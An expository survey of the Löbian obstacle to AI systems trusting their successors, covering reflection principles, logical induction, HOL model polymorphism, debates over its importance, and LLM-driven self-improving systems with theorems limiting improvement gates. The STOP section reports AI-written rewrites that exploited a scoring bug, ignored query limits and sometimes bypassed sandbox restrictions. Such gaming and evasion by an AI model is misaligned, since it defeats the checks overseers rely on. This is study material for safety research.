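Weaver adds a predicate □ to the language of a theory S, where □A means that A is assertible, or that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The enlarged system, S□, can infer □A from any sentence A, on the grounds that anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one. Weaver includes no axiom for inferring A from □A, because it would imply that every proof is valid, including proofs that rely on the axiom itself, which he considers circular. For a similar reason, he does not assume that every sentence containing □ is true or false.

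One axiom of S□ states that its other axioms are assertible. By working through a proof line by line, S□ can then show in a single sentence that all its theorems are assertible:

∀s [ Prov(s) → □(s) ],

where Prov is provability in S□. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not stand in the way, because the conclusion is □φ and not φ.

To use this, Weaver changes the rule for acting so that whenever A permits an action, □A permits it too. Suppose a machine has an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. Under the old rule, the machine would have to go through the proof before acting, because the report establishes only that A is provable. Under the new rule, it infers □A and acts. The rule also helps a machine that has proved "A is true or A is provable" without establishing which, because □A follows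 either way.

The designers have a reason to accept this rule, because Weaver proves that if the axioms of S are true, S□ never proves □A for a false sentence A of arithmetic. The consistency of S alone isn't enough. If S is PA + ¬Con(PA), S□ proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

For successors that act, Weaver uses repeated boxes. Let G be the sentence that the goal is achieved, and let □ᵏG be G with k boxes in front. A₁ may take an action if it proves that the action leads to □ᵏG, with k equal to some number κ₁. For A₂ the number is κ₂, which is one less, and so on. A₁ can then approve A₂ as follows:

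1. If A₁ activates A₂, then A₂ takes some action after proving that the action leads to G with κ₂ boxes.
2. Everything the system proves is assertible, so it is assertible that this action leads to G with κ₂ boxes.
3. It is also assertible that A₂ takes the action. So G with κ₂ boxes is assertible, which adds one box and makes κ₁.

All the agents use the same theory, so none of them loses axioms as in the chain of weaker theories. Instead, the number of boxes decreases, and Weaver keeps it from reaching zero by never fixing its value. He adds infinitely many symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., with axioms stating that each is one more than the next. Any finite number of these axioms can hold of ordinary numbers, and a proof uses only finitely many, so they cause no contradiction. But no ordinary number can be κ₁, because counting down from an ordinary number eventually ends.

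Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He admits that this is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution. He also assumes without proof that his guarantees for S□ carry over to the system with the new symbols. Even if they do, A₁ has not proved that the furnace will stay below 900 degrees, only that this is assertible many times over.

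### Knowing without knowing that one knows

The logics of knowledge and belief that earlier became inconsistent can give up a different premise. In these logics, fact (c) from the proof of Löb's theorem becomes the axiom that whoever knows φ also knows that they know φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* lists this axiom as one of four conditions for Löb's theorem. The other three are that agents can form the self-referential sentence L, that they can draw the consequences of what they know, and that they know every theorem of the logic. The last two hold in all the usual systems, and the paper argues that any humanlike agent can form L, so the axiom is the natural condition to drop. The paper proposes two combined logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's theorem.

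The paper also mentions the option of keeping Löb's theorem and dropping the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Agents could then be sure of the truth of their knowledge only for the particular sentences they knew. The paper leaves this option to future work because it would go against the whole history of Western thought about knowledge.

Blocking Löb's theorem doesn't make the truth principle safe. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that the principle leads to a contradiction even without an axiom about knowing that one knows. The contradiction comes from the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know the sentence, which makes it true. But this argument is a proof of the sentence within the logic, and the agent knows every theorem, so the agent does know it.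 A logic of knowledge that keeps the truth principle therefore has to restrict self-reference or the rule that agents know every theorem.

Programs that act on formal proofs can't use this solution. For provability in a theory such as PA or ZFC, fact (c) is a theorem about what proof checkers do, so designers can't leave it out.

### Probabilities that are almost right about themselves

By Tarski's theorem, a language can't define truth for its own sentences. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a way around this limit. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reports that a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to those sentences.

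Let P(φ) be the probability of the sentence φ. These probabilities must be coherent. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains this as meaning that models can be given weights, adding up to 1, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ holds. A contradiction then has probability 0 and a logical truth has probability 1. The theorems of a chosen theory T, such as ZFC, must also have probability 1.

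Ideally, P(φ) would lie between a and b exactly when the reasoner was certain that it did. But no P can satisfy this. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 1". Then P(G) would be below 1 exactly when the reasoner was certain of G, which means exactly when P(G) was 1. The four authors therefore keep only one direction. For all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P( a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b ) = 1.

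Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the probability were above 30 per cent, the reasoner would be certain of that and therefore certain that the statement was false, so the probability would be 0. If it were below 30 per cent, the reasoner would be certain that the statement was true, so the probability would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 30 per cent. The principle makes the reasoner certain that the value lies between, say, 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, but never certain of the exact value. The reasoner assigns a probability of 30 per cent to the value being slightly below 30 per cent.

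The existence theorem shows that some P satisfies the principle. For each candidate Q, the proof takes the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the correct bounds on Q's values. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some P belongs to the set defined from P itself, so P gives probability 1 to the correct bounds on its own values.

No program can calculate the theorem's P, or even estimate P(φ) to within 1/4 for every φ. If one could, we could write a program k, with access to its own text, that estimates the probability of "k outputs 1", then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T can prove which number k outputs, so the sentence's true probability under P is 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The estimate is therefore wrong by at least 1/2 in either case. The argument applies to any coherent P that gives T's theorems probability 1.

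P also can't assign probability 1 to the claim that it satisfies the principle in general, because a contradiction would follow. So a parent that reasons with P can't assume the principle when it judges its successor. The procrastination paradox also reappeared in this system.

A reader of the announcement found a difficulty for agents that use P to make decisions. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 10 per cent", so that P(G) is 10 per cent. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it should be worth about 9. Action B always yields 5. But the principle hardly restricts the probabilities P assigns conditional on an action the agent is certain not to take. P may therefore assign probability 1 to the agent taking B, and a high probability to G conditional on the agent taking A. Action A then looks worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, which makes P's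 prediction correct.

Some philosophers give sentences degrees of truth instead of probabilities. *Infinitesimally False* defends one such theory, which Hartry Field praised but rejected because of a result by Greg Restall. Restall showed that, for a certain property, a version of the theory with quantifiers proves of each number that it lacks the property, and also proves that some number has it. For the button in the procrastination paradox, this would mean proving for each moment that nobody presses the button then, and also that somebody eventually does.

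### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI replaced the single, uncomputable P with sets of probabilities that a program can compute, one set for each day. Their method, logical induction, treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, and a theorem prover gradually identifies which sentences are theorems. The program sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept missing a pattern that a fast program could find, some trader would exploit it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

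This gives the program a kind of trust in its later judgements. Roughly, assuming that it will later give a sentence a probability above 90 per cent, it already gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90 per cent. It also learns to expect that its theory has no proof of a contradiction below a certain length. That limit can be any length that a program can compute from the day's number, so it may grow extremely fast. The probability of Con(T) itself stays below 1 even in the long run, as it does for every sentence that T doesn't prove.

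Logical induction avoids the argument against computing P because a theorem's probability only has to approach 1 eventually. For the same reason, the results do not guarantee how accurate the probabilities are on any particular day, and the published algorithm is far too slow to use. The results also concern only beliefs, so they do not show that an agent acting on those beliefs would choose good successors. Demski and colleagues tried to fill this gap in 2025 by sketching conditions for agents that maximise expected utility.

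### Model polymorphism

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) keeps ordinary proofs and full certainty. It justifies a system's trust in its own proofs by assuming that very large infinite sets exist. The system works in HOL4 and is the clearest case in which higher-order logic helps a program approve its successors.

Fallenstein and Kumar first prove statements of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ" for a given φ, where HOL is the higher-order logic that HOL4 implements. Kumar and others had already shown that everything HOL proves is true in every model of HOL, so Fallenstein and Kumar needed a model in which the coded version of φ means the same as φ itself. Their software builds this model and proves that the meanings match. The proof assumes a type µ (a type is a collection of objects in higher-order logic) as large as an inaccessible cardinal, which gives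 it room for copies of all the numbers, lists and functions that φ mentions.

This principle works only once, because the proofs it lets one trust may use HOL's ordinary axioms but not the assumption about µ. Assuming three inaccessible cardinals, one inside the next, lets one trust proofs that assume two, so the assumptions again form a descending chain.

Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The table compares three gates it could use.

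| What an update must come with | Can an update keep a gate of the same kind? | What people must assume |
|---|---|---|
| a proof that it is safe until the next update, and an unchanged or deleted gate | yes, but only the identical gate | what HOL proves about safety is true |
| a proof in plain HOL that it and all later versions are safe | no | one inaccessible cardinal |
| a proof that it is safe for t updates if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, for every t | yes, and the gate may change | t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t |

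The last gate uses model polymorphism. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that µ contains t nested inaccessible cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The gate accepts v only with a proof in HOL of

∀t [ LCA(t) → Safe(t, v) ].

Fallenstein and Kumar prove that if HOL proves this sentence, then

∀t [ LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v) ].

So trusting the proof costs one extra cardinal. Now let v₀ be the first version of the operating system.

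1. Engineers prove that v₀ is safe until its first update, which is Safe(0, v₀).
2. Assume LCA(t+1), and suppose that v₀ accepts an update v. The gate has checked the required proof, so Safe(t, v) holds.
3. Since v is safe for t further updates, v₀ is safe for t + 1, which is Safe(t+1, v₀).
4. Therefore ∀t [ LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀) ].

The last line is the sentence the gate requires, with v₀ in place of v. So the gate would accept v₀, or a changed version if people or programs can prove its new gate safe in the same way. Each update uses up one cardinal but leaves one fewer update to justify, so the requirement never gets stricter. The original furnace controller could not approve a copy of itself in this way.

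The system can't prove outright that it is safe for every t. People have to accept LCA(t) for every t, which is far more than ZFC proves. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this assumption follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinite set that set theorists often assume. The method also works better for rules about what must never happen than for goals such as eventually pressing a button, because being safe for any given number of updates doesn't show whether the button ever gets pressed.

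The type µ comes from higher-order logic (HOL). A theorem of HOL about an unspecified type holds for types of every size, so one proof can apply to a model with three inaccessible cardinals and to another with three million. The method gets its name from this use of a different model for each t. But φ can't mention µ, because µ would then have to be smaller than itself.

But the trust comes from the cardinals, which first-order set theory can also describe. ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal is a first-order theory, and it proves that there is a model of HOL in which every LCA(t) holds. HOL4 adds software that produces the proofs and a convenient way to write the theorem.

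By 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar had automated the reflection principles but had not yet used them in a running self-modifying system. They also suggested an extensible version of HOL. Milawa requires a proof that the old checker could have proved whatever a new checker accepts. The extensible HOL would instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, so it could in principle adopt a checker that proves more than the old one.

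### Whether anyone needs to solve the problem

Jacob Steinhardt, the critic who proposed requiring a safety proof with every modification, doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. He was a machine-learning researcher who had also worked on program verification. He asked for concrete examples of the obstacle and said that all the examples he knew from his own work suggested it would not matter.

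Steinhardt mainly argued that an AI chooses its own successors, so it can choose ones that are easy to verify. The AI could sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and record which groups might lead to which. If this record includes every change that could happen, anything it rules out is impossible. A computer can check a finite record completely, and engineers have verified fairly complex systems with such methods.

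The programme's defender admitted that he could not describe a realistic self-rewriting AI that meets the obstacle, but said this was because nobody could yet describe any realistic self-rewriting AI. He imagined a computer simulation of Steinhardt's brain improving itself through billions of small changes. He expected the simulation either to go badly wrong or to give up most of the changes because it could not be confident enough in them. He agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, but thought only something like formal proof could be reliable enough.

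Steinhardt's method works when the first AI can describe what its successor will do. It is unclear how a finite record made in advance could cover the millionth program in the defender's earlier example, though the first AI could decline to build successors it can't describe.

Christiano, whose idea led to the probabilistic principle, also came to doubt that the problem deserved priority. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an AI that shares human goals and makes estimates as well as people do. For such an AI, the value of building a successor is another quantity to estimate. If the successor has the same goals, the AI will tend to see that building it is good, without proving that everything it concludes is true. Christiano therefore expects researchers either to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or to be able to hand it to that AI.

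Some people worried that if designers left out an important kind of reasoning, the AI would reject it as an error, and so would all its successors. Christiano thinks that an AI trying to make correct predictions would adopt whatever reasoning leads to them. He argues that people trust themselves because they have seen how often they are right, not because of an axiom. They can treat their earlier judgement as strong evidence, as they would a wise colleague's, while accepting that new facts may overturn it.

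One reader replied that an AI starting with only first-order theories might never form the idea of the ordinary whole numbers. The reader then suggested that the AI could adopt set theory because it is useful and get the idea from there, but suspected that this explanation was incomplete.

The two sides also disagreed about how many rewrites there would be. Christiano expected tens, not billions, because ten improvements of 30 per cent each would make a system more than 13 times as efficient. It would then be so much better at designing AI that the earlier safety work would be obsolete. If each rewrite independently had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, ten rewrites would all succeed about 90 per cent of the time. A billion rewrites would need a failure rate of about one in ten billion to do as well. Christiano objected to assuming independence for small changes, because related changes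 tend to fail together. He added that older versions can watch newer ones.

Fallenstein changed position considerably in reply, accepting in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* that an AI with the right goals, sound reasoning and a clean design could probably make ten or twenty such improvements safely. Each version would have to monitor the next closely enough to notice bad reasoning or plans to deceive it. Twenty improvements would make the AI about 190 times as efficient, and it could then work out more reliable methods for larger changes.

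Fallenstein was less sure that people could build the first AI with good reason to trust its reasoning in untested situations. According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky at first thought the AI's reasoning would be good enough if it proved fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians found the proofs correct and insightful. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems doesn't test everything the AI would need to do, such as cope with discovering that its basic picture of the world is wrong. Also, nobody can watch a hundred AIs improve themselves to superhuman levels and count how many turn out well.

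Fallenstein also concedes that programs that only help with routine programming on the way to human-level AI could probably rely on a small protected layer that only people can change. In Milawa, for example, a proof about a new checker need not cover the separate code that installs it. Fallenstein thinks such a layer is much less suitable for an AI that acts in the world, because it would tie the AI to one architecture.

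Fallenstein still wants something close to formal proof for decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic. For instance, an AI that needs a new database program could choose the algorithms by informal judgement and then prove that the finished code meets its specification.

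## How far a program can improve without proofs about itself

Most programmers accept new software because it passes tests, without proving anything about it. Several research groups have built programs that rewrite their own code and keep the changes that pass tests. The argument about how far such rewriting could go predates these programs and used compilers as its example.

### Whether a compiler gains more than once

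In a debate with Hanson that began in November 2008, about how suddenly AI might overtake people, Yudkowsky asked why nobody gets faster and faster compilers by repeatedly running an optimising compiler on its own source. He answered that an optimising compiler may make a program faster but must not change its outputs. The gain therefore comes only once, as in the bootstrapping example, where C₂ and C₃ matched.

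Yudkowsky thought that continued improvement would require insight, meaning abstract knowledge that lets a search skip most of the possibilities. His example of a program without it was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. EURISKO used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for the war game Traveller, and it could apply those rules to themselves. It became Traveller champion without having played a human before. But Lenat had to help it weed out bad rules, and eventually its changes to itself stopped leading to new ones.

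Tim Tyler, who had worked on refactoring tools, objected that this treats insight as something a program either has or lacks. Refactoring means rearranging code so that it does the same thing but is easier to read and change. Tyler saw an enormous number of small advances in refactoring over decades, and no sudden jumps. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* he adds that machines already do many refactoring tasks better than people, and expects them to overtake people gradually, in one kind of task after another. A critic replied that people had written the code for every one of those small advances. Progress might look quite different if machines wrote it faster than people could.

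Another reader brought up profile-guided optimisation, in which a compiler records which parts of a program run most often and uses the record to decide what to optimise. The reader called the gains worthwhile but modest. Yudkowsky's argument still applies to this method if the record only counts how often each part runs. A faster version of the compiler follows the same steps on the same test programs, so the counts and the code it produces from them stay the same. Better test programs could bring a further gain, but they would have to come from outside the compiler.

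### A compiler that searches against the clock

Yudkowsky noticed an exception to his own argument. A compiler may not have time to try every possible optimisation. If it stops when its time runs out, a faster version tries more of them and may produce better code.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a compiler spends one hour on each program, trying only arrangements of the machine code that preserve the program's behaviour and keeping the fastest. The first version, C₀, whose own machine code is unoptimised, tries 600 arrangements in that hour.

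| Round | Compiler | Arrangements tried | Output | Speed of the output (C₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C₀ | 600 | C₁ | 1.5 |
| 2 | C₁ | 900 | C₂ | 1.6 |

C₁ finds a better arrangement among the extra 300, so C₂ is faster than C₁. In a third round, C₂ would try 960 arrangements. The byte-for-byte comparison used in bootstrapping would report a mismatch at every round that found a better arrangement, even though nothing would be wrong.

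The second gain is real, but C₀ could have found the same arrangement by searching for an hour and a half, so running the compiler on itself only saves time here. Saving time matters more when the search would otherwise take years.

Yudkowsky expected such gains to level off. He supposed that the extra speed a compiler finds is proportional to the amount of searching it does. If s is a compiler's speed compared with the original, the speed of the next version is then

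1 + ks,

where k is the extra speed that the original compiler's search finds. With his figure of k = 0.2, the speeds are 1.2, 1.24 and 1.248, and they approach 1.25. In general they approach 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, so k = 0.9 would make the compiler almost ten times as fast. If k is 1 or more, the formula sets no limit. Yudkowsky called the proportional rule unrealistic, and the invented compiler above does not follow it, because its second batch of arrangements yields less than its first.

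The dispute therefore depends partly on how much each improvement helps to find the next, which people can measure and which may fall over time. In another online discussion, a participant imagined a program that got more complicated as it got smarter, so that its own code became harder for it to understand.

This kind of search needs no reflection principle, because the engineers prove beforehand that every arrangement the compiler may consider preserves behaviour, however many it considers. The output now depends on the compiler's speed, so the specification has to allow several correct outputs for one source program. The induction over rounds of self-compilation still works with that change. The Gödel machine with a faster searcher had no such advance guarantee about the extra proofs it would read.

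### Programs that rewrite their own tools

In three systems from 2023 and 2025, language models write the changes, which partly meets the condition in the critic's reply to Tyler. A language model relies on ordinary code, often called a scaffold, to send it questions, run its answers and decide what to do next. The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their scaffolds, and AlphaEvolve rewrites whatever code its users select.

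| System | What it can change | What accepts a change | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | the scaffold that improves other programs | average score on sample tasks | 21.2% to 75.1% on one new task, 20.6% to 22.1% on another |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | a coding agent's tools and working methods | a check that it can still edit code, then benchmark scores | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot |
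| AlphaEvolve | blocks of code that the user marks | a scoring program that the user writes | 23% faster for one part of Gemini's training code |

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program they called an improver. Given a program and a way to score it, the improver prompts GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored an improver by the average score of the programs it produced for a sample task, working out a hidden rule from partly wrong data.

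After four rounds, one of the better improvers beat the original on all five new tasks it was tried on, by between 1.5 and 54 percentage points. GPT-3.5 did much worse. Only 12 per cent of its runs led to an improvement of at least 3 per cent, and on average its rewrites made the improver worse. These results fit both Tyler's view that insight into code comes in degrees and Yudkowsky's view that a program with too little insight gains nothing from access to its own code.

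The only check on rewrites was a score, which was sometimes wrong. An oversight in the scoring code gave an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent to an improver that returned its predictions in an unexpected format. When the researchers did not enforce limits on how often programs could query the model, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver favoured them. In a separate test of 10,000 rewrites, 0.42 per cent of GPT-4's contained code that appeared to bypass a restriction on what programs could do, and adding a warning did not lower the rate.

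In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the Gödel machine's requirement for proof because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. For instance, a new tool might help one language model and confuse another. Their system starts with one coding agent, which runs on a fixed language model and can execute commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent analyzes records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring are more likely to be picked.

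Over 80 rounds, the agents gained more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected both. A Gödel machine could accept such a step, but only after proving that it would lead to a better result later.

An experiment with a fixed rewriter bears on Yudkowsky's k. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes but continued when the improved agents made them, so better agents seemed to be better at improving agents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

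How a gate measures improvement also matters. On the 50 Polyglot tasks the system used to judge its agents, the success rate rose from 14 to 38 per cent, but on the full benchmark it rose to only 30.7 per cent. Choosing the best of many agents on a small set of tasks favours those that happen to suit these tasks, so the gate's score overstated the gain by nearly half. Most of the gain was nevertheless genuine. The agent developed on SWE-bench, without any Polyglot tasks, solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent. When both agents used a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the original agent solved 19 per cent.

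*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that rewrites code for other purposes. The user marks the parts that may change and supplies a program that scores the result. Gemini models propose edits, the system runs and scores each new version, and the models use the best versions to propose further edits. AlphaEvolve is therefore limited to problems where a program can grade the solutions. For some of these problems, the grading can be as reliable as a proof. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and anyone can confirm that the method is correct by working through the algebra.

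AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of the language model it runs on, so part of its benefit feeds back into the system. All the figures here are Google's own. Google Cloud puts the saving at 1 per cent of Gemini's training time, so the part that AlphaEvolve made 23 per cent faster must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total. A saving of 1 per cent leaves little to put into further improvement, though it was one result among several. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind credits the system with ideas for compiler optimisations that cut the storage space software needs by nearly 9 per cent, and says it took two days to find better rules for managing fast memory, a job that previously took people months.

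*Magellan* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to improve LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software. It rewrites LLVM's policy for when to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. A poor decision can make the compiled program slower or larger, but not wrong, as long as the code that carries out the replacement is correct. Engineers can therefore let an unverified system choose the policy and then test whether the policy helps.

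The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for keeping its archive and choosing parents, but later systems make more of the process changeable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces its modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure that covers an agent and all its descendants. This measure is a little closer to the Gödel machine's comparison of entire futures, though it relies on results rather than proofs. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) cites, develops the evaluators along with the agents. Changing the tests this way may keep them from becoming too easy, but it may also let them drift away from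 what people want.

### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

A program can improve itself without reasoning about its own proofs, since none of the systems above needs a theory of proofs to decide what to accept. People sometimes confuse this with the question of whether anyone can guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement without such reasoning. Test scores can't provide that guarantee, because a program that has improved in every test so far may still get worse.

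In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues ask what any automatic gate can guarantee, whether it uses proofs, tests or another program's judgement. They give each program p a true score J(p). In their simplest example, J(p) is 1 if p eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate V takes the current program p and a proposed successor q, and must always finish with a decision. The ideal gate would accept q exactly when J(q) is greater than J(p).

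No such gate exists. Let p be a program that always outputs 0, so J(p) is 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that has access to its own text and does the following on input 0:

1. It runs the gate V on p and q.
2. If V accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If V rejects q, it outputs 1.

If V accepts q, then J(q) is 0 and V has accepted a program that is no better. If V rejects q, then J(q) is 1 and V has rejected an improvement. Rice's theorem implies that V is wrong about some program, and this proof constructs such a program from V's own code.

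The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some behaviour scores higher than another. It does not cover speed, because two programs can behave identically while one runs faster. So it does not rule out a compiler that rewrites itself to do the same job in less time.

No search program S can always return an improvement from a list of proposals that contains one, even though this task is easier than judging every proposal correctly. This holds even if S can read the code of the program e that produces the list. We can write e so that its first proposal, q, runs S on e and outputs 0 if S returns q and 1 otherwise, while all the other proposals are copies of p. If S returns q or a copy of p, it has not returned an improvement. If S returns nothing, it has missed q, which is an improvement in that case.

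Random decisions do not help either. If a gate tosses coins and gives the right answer at least two times in three for every pair of programs, an ordinary program could follow every possible sequence of tosses and give the majority answer. That program would be the perfect gate that the first theorem rules out. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists, and someone who sees enough of the gate's decisions may learn to predict them. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person.

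These results describe the worst case, in which a program runs the check that decides whether to accept its own rewrites. A bug in the scoring code and some unenforced limits caused the Self-Taught Optimizer's more ordinary failures.

### What time limits restore, and what they miss

A gate with a time limit can do what the ideal gate could not, if it uses a more modest score. This bounded score is 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The search program runs the current program and each of a fixed number of proposals for T steps, and returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score than the current program. It also limits the time for producing each proposal. The search always finishes and never returns a program that fails to improve the bounded score. If a proposal that would improve the score arrives in time, the search returns an improvement.

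The self-referential program no longer causes trouble. It has to run the whole search before it outputs anything, and the search includes running candidates for T steps each, so it can't finish within T steps and its bounded score is 0. The limits can vary, but the search program must be able to calculate them before it starts.

The bounded score can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of programs that, in a small case, face ten tasks under a time limit. The true score counts every task a program eventually solves, while the bounded score counts only those it solves in time.

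| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each program speeds up one task and gives up on another that its predecessor solved slowly. The gate measures only the gain, so it accepts every step. None of the programs refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. The broader measure gets worse at every step in this example, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did improve on the full Polyglot benchmark, though by less than its gate indicated.

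This is a loss only if people can wait for an answer, in which case p₀ is better than p₅. If an answer is worthless after the deadline, p₅ is better and the bounded score is the right measure. An occasional test with a much longer time limit would reveal the decline. It is an open question how fast performance could fall between such tests if the program proposing changes adapts to their timing.

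### A gate that refuses some good rewrites

The theorems rule out a gate that accepts every improvement and rejects every bad rewrite. A gate can avoid missing improvements by accepting every rewrite, or avoid bad rewrites by rejecting every one. A gate that never accepts a bad rewrite can be useful if it accepts some rewrites. One way to build such a gate is to require a proof that J(q) is greater than J(p), in a system that proves only truths. Each accepted successor then has a higher true score than the program before it, so the decline in the table can't happen.

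For the simple score above, the gate can rely on a weaker assumption, that the theory it uses for proofs is consistent. Whoever proposes q states how many steps q takes to output 1, and the gate checks this by running q for that many steps. The gate then needs a proof only that p never outputs 1 on input 0. This is a universal statement, so it is true if the theory that proves it is consistent.

Such a gate must refuse infinitely many improvements. Let q be a program that always outputs 1. Replacing p with q is then an improvement exactly when p never outputs 1 on input 0. If the gate missed only finitely many of these improvements, a machine could list every program that never outputs 1 on input 0 by going through all the proofs the gate accepts and adding the exceptions. It could then decide whether any given program ever outputs 1 on input 0 by running the program while checking for it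 on the list. Turing's theorem that no machine can decide which programs stop also rules this out.

This limit applies to every proof system whose proofs a machine can check, so it remains in a logic of any order. It is also separate from the Löbian obstacle, which arises only when the argument for q depends on the truth of proofs that q has not yet found, as it did for the furnace controller A₂.
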